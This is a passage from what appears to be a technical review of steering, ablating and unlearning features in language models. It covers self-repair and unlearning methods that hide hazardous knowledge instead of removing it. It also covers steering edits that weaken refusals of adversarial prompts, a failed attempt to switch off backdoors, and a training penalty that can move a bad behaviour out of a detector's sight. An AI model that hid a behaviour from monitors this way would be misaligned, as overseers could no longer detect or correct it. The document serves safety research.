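Selecting features by their effect on the model's output has worked better. Arad and colleagues gave each SAE feature an output score, which measures whether steering with the feature promotes the words that its direction points to. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while features that closely tracked the input were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed a model's confidence in its next token. In all three models tested, steering worked much better with these features than with every feature, and also better than with features selected by output score.

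The same approach works for single neurons, which researchers had largely abandoned in favour of SAE features. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active, so it acts as a steering vector that certain inputs switch on. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John". By their count, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. However, changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons.

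A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons by both what activates them and what they write. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as vectors from trained methods, without labelled examples or separate training. This is encouraging for developers because they can work out from the model itself what a neuron writes before they intervene. It also fits the result for the green features, where knowing what a feature leads to helped more than another description of the feature.

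Developers also want to know how strongly to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) defined a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They tried to predict steerability from the geometry of the SAE, in particular from how close a feature's direction is to those of its 50 nearest neighbours. All the features had already passed a basic test for a causal effect.

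Features with close neighbours needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength was −0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. Using geometry to separate easily steered features from the rest gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. But geometry explained almost none of the variance in required strength, so it can help choose which features to try first, though not how strongly to steer them.

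Khan and colleagues' explanation is that pushing a model along one direction also moves it along similar directions, and the behaviour changes sooner if those directions promote refusal too. This should make a developer cautious, since a feature might be easy to steer because the push affects many other features, which could make it less specific. The team did not measure side effects and tested only increases in refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tried to forecast side effects from simple statistics about each feature, and found that the best predictor differed between models.

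### How far a developer can rely on these predictions

The most useful evidence comes from tests that resemble the planned intervention. Output scores and changes in token confidence predict steering well because both measure a feature's effect on the output, much as a small trial of the steering would. Causal tracing restores what a model normally computes, and is a poor guide to where a developer can overwrite it. Connections and geometry predict better than causal tracing but less well than output measures, and they can narrow a list of candidates but not identify the best one.

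A causal test should resemble the planned intervention in its operation as well as its prompt. Fact forcing used the same noisy input as tracing and had the same target answer, yet tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in success, because the edit changed weights, whereas tracing restored activations. Similarly, raising a feature may induce misalignment even if lowering it doesn't remove it, as Vetter and colleagues found with persona features. A developer who plans to suppress a feature should therefore choose between candidates by suppressing each one at the intended strength, on prompts that weren't used to select them.

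## Whether suppressing the feature removes the behaviour

A developer can suppress a feature on new prompts and measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer on them. Usually the developer also wants the behaviour to remain absent on prompts nobody has tried, and sometimes after other people have retrained the model. Evidence that amplifying the feature produces the behaviour does not show that suppressing it will achieve either of these goals.

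### Sufficiency, necessity and bottlenecks

Over a given range of prompts, a feature is *sufficient* for a behaviour if raising it produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if ablating it stops the behaviour. Neither implies the other. Suppose a model insults the user whenever feature A or feature B is active. Raising A produces insults, so A is sufficient, but ablating A changes nothing on prompts where B is also active. In a second model, the insults require both features. Ablating A always stops them, so A is necessary, but raising A alone does nothing. A developer who searched by steering would find A in the first model, even though suppressing it there leaves some of the insults, and could miss it in the second, where suppressing it would stop them all.

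A feature is a bottleneck only if every route to the behaviour passes through it. This is a stronger property than being necessary on the prompts in a test. In the first model, ablating A would stop every insult in a test where B stayed inactive, but B could still produce insults later. No number of successful tests can prove that a feature is a bottleneck, because a single exception would show that it isn't. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressed behaviour could return while the targeted features stayed suppressed, so a feature can be a useful "causal handle" without being a complete bottleneck.

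### Routes that an edit leaves open

The simplest reason a behaviour can survive suppression of the feature is that the model has parallel routes to it, as in the example with f1 and f2. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths.

An SAE can also split one concept across several features. In their study of personas, Danilov and colleagues assume that a concept occupies about 2.5 features, based on estimates of 1.5 to 3 for other SAEs. If each input involving the concept activates only one of those features, and the inputs are divided equally among them, each feature covers 1/2.5 = 40% of the inputs. Ablating one feature would then leave the concept intact on the other 60%.

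The SAE's features may not capture all of the concept. Clamping normally leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the edit doesn't remove any information about the concept that the error contains. A developer could discard the error, but would also lose everything else the SAE failed to capture.

### Self-repair

Later layers may also make up for what an edit removed, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between names, where backup heads took over from ablated ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied it as the "Hydra effect" by ablating whole layers while models recalled facts.

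In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, with how much that score fell after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

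Part of the repair needs no backup component. Before producing its output, a model divides the final vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the correct token's score as

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

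In an invented example, the original score is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. In the paper's experiments, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the paper presents this figure as only a rough indication.

Another part comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A developer can't easily prevent this by ablating those neurons too, because different neurons are involved on different prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the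 tokens examined.

Newer experiments have made backups easier to find. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the three main Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component for as long as the main heads are working. They therefore score each head by

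effect of ablating it after the main heads are gone − effect of ablating it before

A backup whose effect grows from 0 to 2 after the removal scores 2, while a head whose effect is 3 both before and after scores 0. This score identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the original three heads. A developer who has suppressed one feature should therefore repeat the search in the edited model, since the first search may have been unable to find the backup.

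Ahmad and colleagues question whether such components really switch on after an ablation. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal in those neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

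Here λ is the dose, 1 in the normal model and 0 when the signal is gone. The slope γ was negative for 52 components, which the team calls counterweights. With invented values of own = 0.5 and γ = −2, a counterweight contributes −1.5 in the normal model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule throughout, though the change can look like a response to the damage. A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed level at first and then risen.

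The team had selected components that write words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Both kinds of repair can also occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly as more heads were removed, while other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression remained. This second kind of repair therefore has a limit, and a developer who suppresses more components may eventually get past it.

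Most of this research measures how well a model predicts a name, a fact or the next word. It gives developers good reason to check for self-repair after suppressing a behaviour like blackmail, but they can't use it to predict how much self-repair will occur.

### When steering works and ablation does not

In their August 2026 persona study, Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with each feature in both directions, at twice the feature's peak activation, and collected 72 outputs per feature. They kept only features with a consistent effect, such as making a character more poetic or turning it back into a helpful assistant. In a preliminary check, however, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

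Danilov and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, for two reasons. The SAE may have split the representation, so that other features still carried it after the ablation. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one position what the researchers removed at another. Steering avoids both problems because it adds a strong signal and doesn't depend on removing every copy.

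Another of their results fits this explanation. Two features are active mainly when the model writes as a character or storyteller. Subtracting either one moved the model back towards its assistant voice, and subtracting both had the strongest effect. Subtraction at this strength changes the activation much more than ablation does. It can push the activation well past the point where the feature is absent, and so outweigh whatever else carries the same information.

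But a feature that plays little part in the behaviour could produce the same pattern if strong steering created an effect that doesn't normally occur. Between 40% and 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, also passed the team's test for a consistent effect. Most of those effects were incoherent, and no random direction brought back the assistant as the selected features did. This makes the explanation less likely for the selected features. The study gives no figures for the ablation check. Ablating all the suspected carriers together, at every token, would be a better test of redundancy. Danilov and colleagues don't claim that the two character features are necessary or sufficient.

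A single feature sometimes controls nearly all of a behaviour. In one narrow multiple-choice setting that Anthropic described in November 2025, suppressing one feature nearly ended an unwanted behaviour and raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Researchers therefore need to test for redundancy in each case.

Strong steering can also fail. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off 16 models' backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Steering along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but somebody who only suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

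### Hiding knowledge and removing it

The difference between blocking a behaviour and removing what produces it is especially important in unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. Developers might use it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. They usually check by testing the model on that subject, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer expresses it in that test.

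In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge instead of removing it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that some models scored close to 25% on the usual four-option test, which is what guessing would produce. Yet when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers themselves, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known before unlearning.

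The study describes two broad ways a method can hide knowledge without removing it. Some methods train the model to disrupt its own processing when the input is about the forbidden subject, much like a backdoor triggered by that subject. Others let the model compute the answer but suppress it shortly before the output. Methods of the first kind gave the most convincing results on the usual test, so a developer choosing by test score could easily pick one that only hides the knowledge.

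The probability test is limited too, because a model that ranks the right answer first among four options may not be able to produce it unaided. Four-option questions also don't measure whether someone could use the model to carry out an attack. But the result still shows that a score near chance is poor evidence of removal.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from outside the model. By changing the questions and using strategic prompts, its researchers found that a model can appear to forget information without resisting its recovery. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though this is the maximum and not the typical result. The finding matters for companies that offer a model only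 through a chat window, because users can change the prompt even though they can't access the model's internals.

### Edits aimed at the right mechanism

These failures might come from editing the wrong part of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. Earlier components retrieve stored information about a subject and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Editing the second stage may block one form of answer but leave the fact available for others.

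Guo and colleagues tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays, in two Gemma models and one Llama model:

1. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer.
2. They took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest as the place where the model looks up the sport.
3. They trained only the multilayer perceptrons in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while keeping other facts and general language ability intact.
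4. They did the same with components chosen by causal tracing, by other methods and at random, and also trained the whole model for comparison.

To see whether the edits lasted, they retrained each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so an improvement on the second half suggests that the model had kept those facts. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

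Two other tests support the same explanation. The lookup edits carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, although the training used only sentence completion. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing. Of all the methods, the lookup edits made the original sport hardest for probes to recover.

This is a partial reply to Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will succeed. Guo and colleagues agree that tracing is a poor guide, because it favours components with a large effect on the output, but argue that a developer can do better by finding out what each stage contributes. The two studies also measured different things. Editing may change the answer at many layers but produce a lasting change at only a few.

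The evidence for lasting removal is narrower than the claim. The retraining test was informative only when the team edited selected athletes. When the team edited every athlete in a sport, retraining on half of them revealed the answer for the rest. With a broader set of facts, none of the edited models relearned much, whichever part the team had edited. Even when the method worked best, about a fifth of the information returned. These results may not extend to a tendency such as deception, because a fact about one athlete has a clear lookup stage and nobody has shown that a tendency has one.

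### When partial suppression is enough

A developer doesn't always need to target a feature that the behaviour can't occur without. If a model flatters users in 20% of conversations and an edit lowers that to 2%, the edit is useful even though the tendency remains, because each failure does little harm and few people will look for prompts that bring the flattery back.

The calculation changes when one failure is serious and people can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

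1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Adding a second safeguard that stops 90% of the remaining successes would lower that 63% to about 10%. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, but a prompt that gets past one may also be good at getting past the other.

How well an edit protects against misuse also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep a run-time edit in place, watch for repeated attempts to get around it and block accounts. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applies SAE edits only under certain conditions, to suppress harmful knowledge while preserving more safe knowledge. Such an edit can be useful on a hosted model even if it only hides the knowledge, as long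 as it still works when users reword their requests. It gives far less protection on a downloadable model, because users can switch it off or retrain the weights.

Partial suppression can also be enough for an experiment. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognise a test, it could learn that suspicion affected the model's behaviour without eliminating all of the suspicion. However, an experiment in which the behaviour did not change would be hard to interpret, because the remaining suspicion might have been enough to keep the model behaving well.

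## Whether the intervention leaves other behaviour intact

An edit that completely removes an unwanted behaviour can still make a model worse, because the feature that causes that behaviour may also contribute to behaviour the developer wants to keep. Such a feature falls short of Woodward's ideal of one cause with one effect.

### When good and bad behaviour share a cause

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied one form, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. But a model should change its answer if it was wrong and the user supplies evidence. The team measured both kinds of change in four open-weight models on four question sets.

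Training a model to resist pressure often made it less likely to correct its mistakes when given evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, gave in 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when the evidence came as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as a personal claim. Training for both abilities at once helped, but the two still didn't improve together in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

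Ma and colleagues then ranked neurons and attention heads by how much they contributed to each behaviour. On one dataset, the two lists of 50 neurons shared 32 to 45, depending on the model. The directions for the two behaviours also overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At a similarity of 0.6, pushing the model by 10 along one direction also moves it by 6 along the other. In their patching experiments, the team tested each set of components only on its own behaviour, so the overlap suggests but doesn't prove a shared mechanism.

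Directions can also overlap when the behaviours have nothing to do with each other, since a model packs many features into one space. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the collateral damage of an edit as the average, over all the other features f, of

(f·(x − h))²

where h is the activation before the edit and x is the activation after it. If an edit changes three other readings by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, its collateral damage is (0 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.087. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell as collateral damage rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

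One steering method minimises collateral damage while reaching a chosen alignment with the target direction. At equal steering success, it improved accuracy by up to 20% over simply adding a vector. But nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the method estimates the damage from activations on reference text. A safeguard that is seldom active in that text would count for little in the estimate unless the developer gave it extra weight.

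### Doses outside the normal range

Strong steering can damage a model's abilities even along a well-chosen direction. A model's activations usually occupy only part of the available space, and *Why Steering Works* assumes that the model's abilities decay as steering moves an activation away from that part. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) illustrates this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for concepts such as days of the week lie along a curved surface. Steering in a straight line from one day to another moves the activations off that surface and produces unnatural outputs, while steering along the surface moves the output smoothly from each day to the next.

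Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. For all 29, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

Raising a feature could affect behaviour outside the feature's subject. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Raising an anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while raising a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. More encouragingly, raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories without making the model less accurate on the bias test.

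O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much higher price when they clamped a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini:

| Refusal feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
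| Clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The team found no refusals in the benchmark results, so refusals don't explain the loss of accuracy. To see whether the refusal feature was a special case, they clamped a feature for Western philosophy, and accuracy sometimes fell further. The damage therefore seems to come largely from holding a single feature at a high value, whatever the feature represents. A plain instruction to consider safety left the MMLU score at 68.0%. It also reduced the success of multi-turn attacks slightly more than the stronger clamp did, although the model refused fewer unsafe single prompts.

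### Three kinds of specificity

Tests like MMLU can detect broad damage of this sort but may miss damage to a particular safeguard. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity** means that it keeps closely related behaviour. An edit against needless refusals, for example, should leave the model refusing harmful requests.
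- **Robust specificity** means that it keeps this related behaviour when the inputs change, for instance when users word harmful requests so as to get past its safeguards.

They measure each kind by the difference

Δ = m(steered) − m(original)

where m is a score on which higher is better. If a safety score falls from 0.97 to 0.93, Δ is −0.04.

Goyal and Daumé tested two Llama models, one Qwen model and one Gemma model, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and compared five steering methods:

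- *Difference in means* subtracts the average activation on bad examples from the average on good ones.
- *Linear probing* uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two kinds of example.
- *A supervised steering vector* comes from training a vector to make the desired answers more likely.
- *Rank-one representation fine-tuning* combines the classifier's objective with that training.
- *Partial orthogonalisation* removes from the target direction some of what it shares with a direction the developer wants to protect.

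The first task was to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In the main experiment, the training data for the first four methods also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the steering vector would preserve those refusals. The table gives each model's original score and the range of Δ across the five methods. Safety is 1 minus a classifier's harm score.

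| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

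On the usual checks, only one of the 20 combinations of model and editing method significantly damaged general abilities, and only four significantly reduced safety on ordinary harmful requests. But safety on adversarial prompts fell in all 20. Llama 3.1 8B lost between a third and just over half of its original score on these prompts.

In the second task, the edit was supposed to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, if the text names a different winner of the 1994 college basketball championship, the model should give that name. In the control test, models got the same questions without any text. In the robustness test, they got the questions with a text on a related topic that didn't contain the answer, such as one about the 1996 championship.

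| Model | Follows the updated text | Correct with no text | Correct with an irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 (+0.17 to +0.22) | 0.49 (−0.06 to +0.03) | 0.46 (−0.25 to −0.21) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 (+0.21 to +0.27) | 0.42 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.25 (−0.24 to −0.17) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 (+0.08 to +0.15) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.00) | 0.22 (−0.18 to −0.14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 (+0.08 to +0.14) | 0.18 (−0.04 to +0.02) | 0.14 (−0.13 to −0.10) |

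The steered models relied more on the supplied text whether or not it was relevant. With one method, Qwen's accuracy when given an irrelevant text fell from 25% to 1%. This looks like another case of shared computation, since the same reliance on the text helps when the text is relevant and causes errors when it isn't.

In the refusal task, Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests in adversarial wording had activations close to those of harmless requests. This plausibly explains why pushing the model towards answering harmless requests also made it more likely to answer the disguised harmful ones, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a space with thousands of dimensions. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training data made little difference to the results, so including them hadn't provided much protection.

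A developer could add adversarial prompts to the data used to tune the edit, although Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks. Their results show that good performance on ordinary harmful requests is weak evidence of safety under attack. However, they tested fairly small models and directions built with labelled examples, so their results don't show how SAE features would perform on the same tests.

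### Partial orthogonalisation

Partial orthogonalisation was the only one of the five methods designed from the start to protect a related behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, developed it after finding that the obvious edit against needless refusals also stopped justified ones. They computed a "false refusal" direction w by subtracting the average activation on ordinary harmless requests from the average on harmless requests that look harmful. A "true refusal" direction v came from the same calculation with harmful requests. The method then changes w to

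w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

where v has length 1 and λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then λ = 1 gives w′ = (0, 0.8), which is at a right angle to v. With λ = 0.5, the result is (0.3, 0.8), which keeps half of the overlap. The developer then ablates w′ instead of w.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the correction made a large difference:

| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but harmful-looking requests answered |
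|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, after orthogonalisation | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Both uncorrected directions had a strong causal effect on needless refusals, but neither was a valid target for an edit meant to preserve justified refusals. Orthogonalisation solved most of that problem, but it left about 40% of the needless refusals in place.

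The method still reduced robustness. When Goyal and Daumé used it on Llama 3.1 8B, safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by only 0.03, but safety on adversarial prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.30. The method protects a direction computed from ordinary harmful requests, and adversarial wording can move a request's activation away from the activations of those requests. On the task with supplied texts, accuracy with an irrelevant text fell by 0.10 to 0.22.

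Other attempts to separate behaviours in this way have also had limited success. Ma and colleagues orthogonalised the directions for yielding to pressure and responding to evidence, which raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. They counted a setting as selective if the model didn't yield more often and got better at using evidence in both forms. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that orthogonalisation makes the difference between warmth and sycophancy clearer but doesn't eliminate interference between traits. Hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, which makes it difficult to learn a direction for warmth alone. Even if two directions are orthogonal at one layer, later layers may combine them.

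### What larger benchmarks have found

Researchers have since measured side effects across many more behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. They call unintended changes "entanglement" and measure them as

√(average of (steered score − original score)²)

over the datasets that the edit was not meant to affect. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points. It would also be 10 if the fourth score had risen by 20, so a developer needs to look at the individual scores as well.

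Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. This is much better than the results for Phi-3 Mini, perhaps partly because the benchmark's standard procedure rejects edits that change too much of how the model responds to ordinary instructions, as measured by its predictions. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were affected most, by up to 76%. Some side effects differed between models. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

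Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the edit only when a prompt's activation resembles a chosen pattern. This often reduced side effects without making the edit less effective. It worked poorly for social bias because the test prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the edit was applied too often. Even with conditional steering, Llama 3.1 8B became more biased and answered more harmful requests after an edit meant to reduce contradictory answers.

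A narrower edit might also do less damage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes activation capping, which intervenes only when activations have moved into an undesirable region. With a cap of 5, for example, a reading of 9 would become 5, while a reading of 3 would not change. The paper argues that such edits should keep activations closer to their normal range, though this doesn't guarantee that every related behaviour stays intact.

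Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models and measured the effects on a list of 67 behaviours. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The dominant pattern was a trade-off between long, detailed answers and short ones, so many of these side effects were changes in style, some of which a developer might not mind.

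Steering behaviour A often affected behaviour B differently from how steering B affected A. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' directions can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

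Ong and colleagues could predict side effects better by estimating how steering one layer would change a later one, using only ordinary text from the unsteered model. For the side effects they predicted to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

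A successful result on the target behaviour can be misleading. In experiments on social bias, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The overall scores did not show this problem.

More recent work limits side effects when choosing an edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) searches for the layer and strength that change the target behaviour most while keeping losses small on a set of protected benchmarks. It then runs further tests without changing the chosen edit. The edits worked much better than several controls, but some still damaged abilities the protected benchmarks didn't cover, and their effects didn't always carry over to open-ended writing. Developers can now limit the side effects they measure, but no method reliably prevents others.

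### The same edit for two purposes

How much specificity an edit needs depends on what it is for. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether flattery explains why an automated grader gives a model high marks. The researcher suppresses a flattery feature and asks the model a fixed set of test questions. A company considers using the same edit in its public assistant. With invented figures, the results and requirements might be:

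| Measure | Original | Edited | Δ (points) | Needed for the experiment | Needed for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without flattery | 60% | 95% | +35 | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Correct answers to test questions | 80% | 78% | −2 | At least 75% | At least 75% |
| Mistakes corrected after the user gives evidence | 70% | 40% | −30 | No requirement | At least 65% |
| Ordinary harmful requests refused | 97% | 96% | −1 | No requirement | At least 95% |
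| Adversarial harmful requests refused | 85% | 60% | −25 | No requirement | At least 80% |

The edit is good enough for the experiment, where accuracy matters because a large drop could lower the grades by itself. The test questions contain no evidence from users and no harmful requests, so changes in how the model handles those don't affect the experiment. The edit fails two of the requirements for the assistant, but it would have passed if the company had tested only flattery, accuracy and ordinary harmful requests.

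If the assistant responded to a million requests, 10,000 of them adversarial and harmful, the edit would reduce the number of flattering answers from 400,000 to 50,000 and increase the number of harmful requests the assistant answered from 1,500 to 4,000. The company would have to judge whether 350,000 fewer flattering answers could justify 2,500 more harmful ones, which depends on how much damage each kind can do.

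## Whether a feature should be changed through training

The company with the flattering assistant could also try to train the flattery away. With a run-time edit, the assistant loses whatever else depended on the edited direction. During training, the weights can adjust to limit that loss, and the company can include examples of behaviour it wants to keep. But changing the weights also makes the result harder to predict, because the evidence about what a feature does comes from the model before they changed.

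### What a penalty on a feature rewards

Suppose a detector p reads a model's activity h and gives a higher number when an unwanted behaviour seems to be present. A developer can add that reading to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + k·p(h)

Here L_task is the model's error on the training examples, and k sets how much weight the detector gets. The second term can fall because the behaviour goes away, or because the behaviour continues but the detector no longer tracks it.

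In an example using the invented model that misbehaves whenever f1 + f2 is at least 1, the detector reads f1 and k is 1. The training examples slightly favour the misbehaviour, so the task error is 0.5 when the model misbehaves and 1 when it does not.

| State of the model | f1 | f2 | Misbehaves | L_task | p(h) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Behaviour gone | 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
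| Behaviour moved to f2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Moving the behaviour to f2 gives the lowest total. Ablating f1 would have stopped the behaviour before training, so the causal finding was correct, but training has since changed the model. Self-repair can have a similar effect, though it relies on components the model already has, whereas training can build new ones. If the training examples did not favour the behaviour, removing it and moving it to f2 would give equal totals, and the outcome would depend on which change the optimiser could reach more easily.

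### Supplying the trait during fine-tuning

One way to use a feature in training involves no penalty at all. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, and a technique called preventative steering, which adds the *unwanted* direction while the model trains. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

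1. Prompt the model to answer questions in a way that shows the trait, then in a way that shows its opposite, and keep the answers that an AI judge confirms.
2. Take the difference between the average activations on the two sets, which is the persona vector v.
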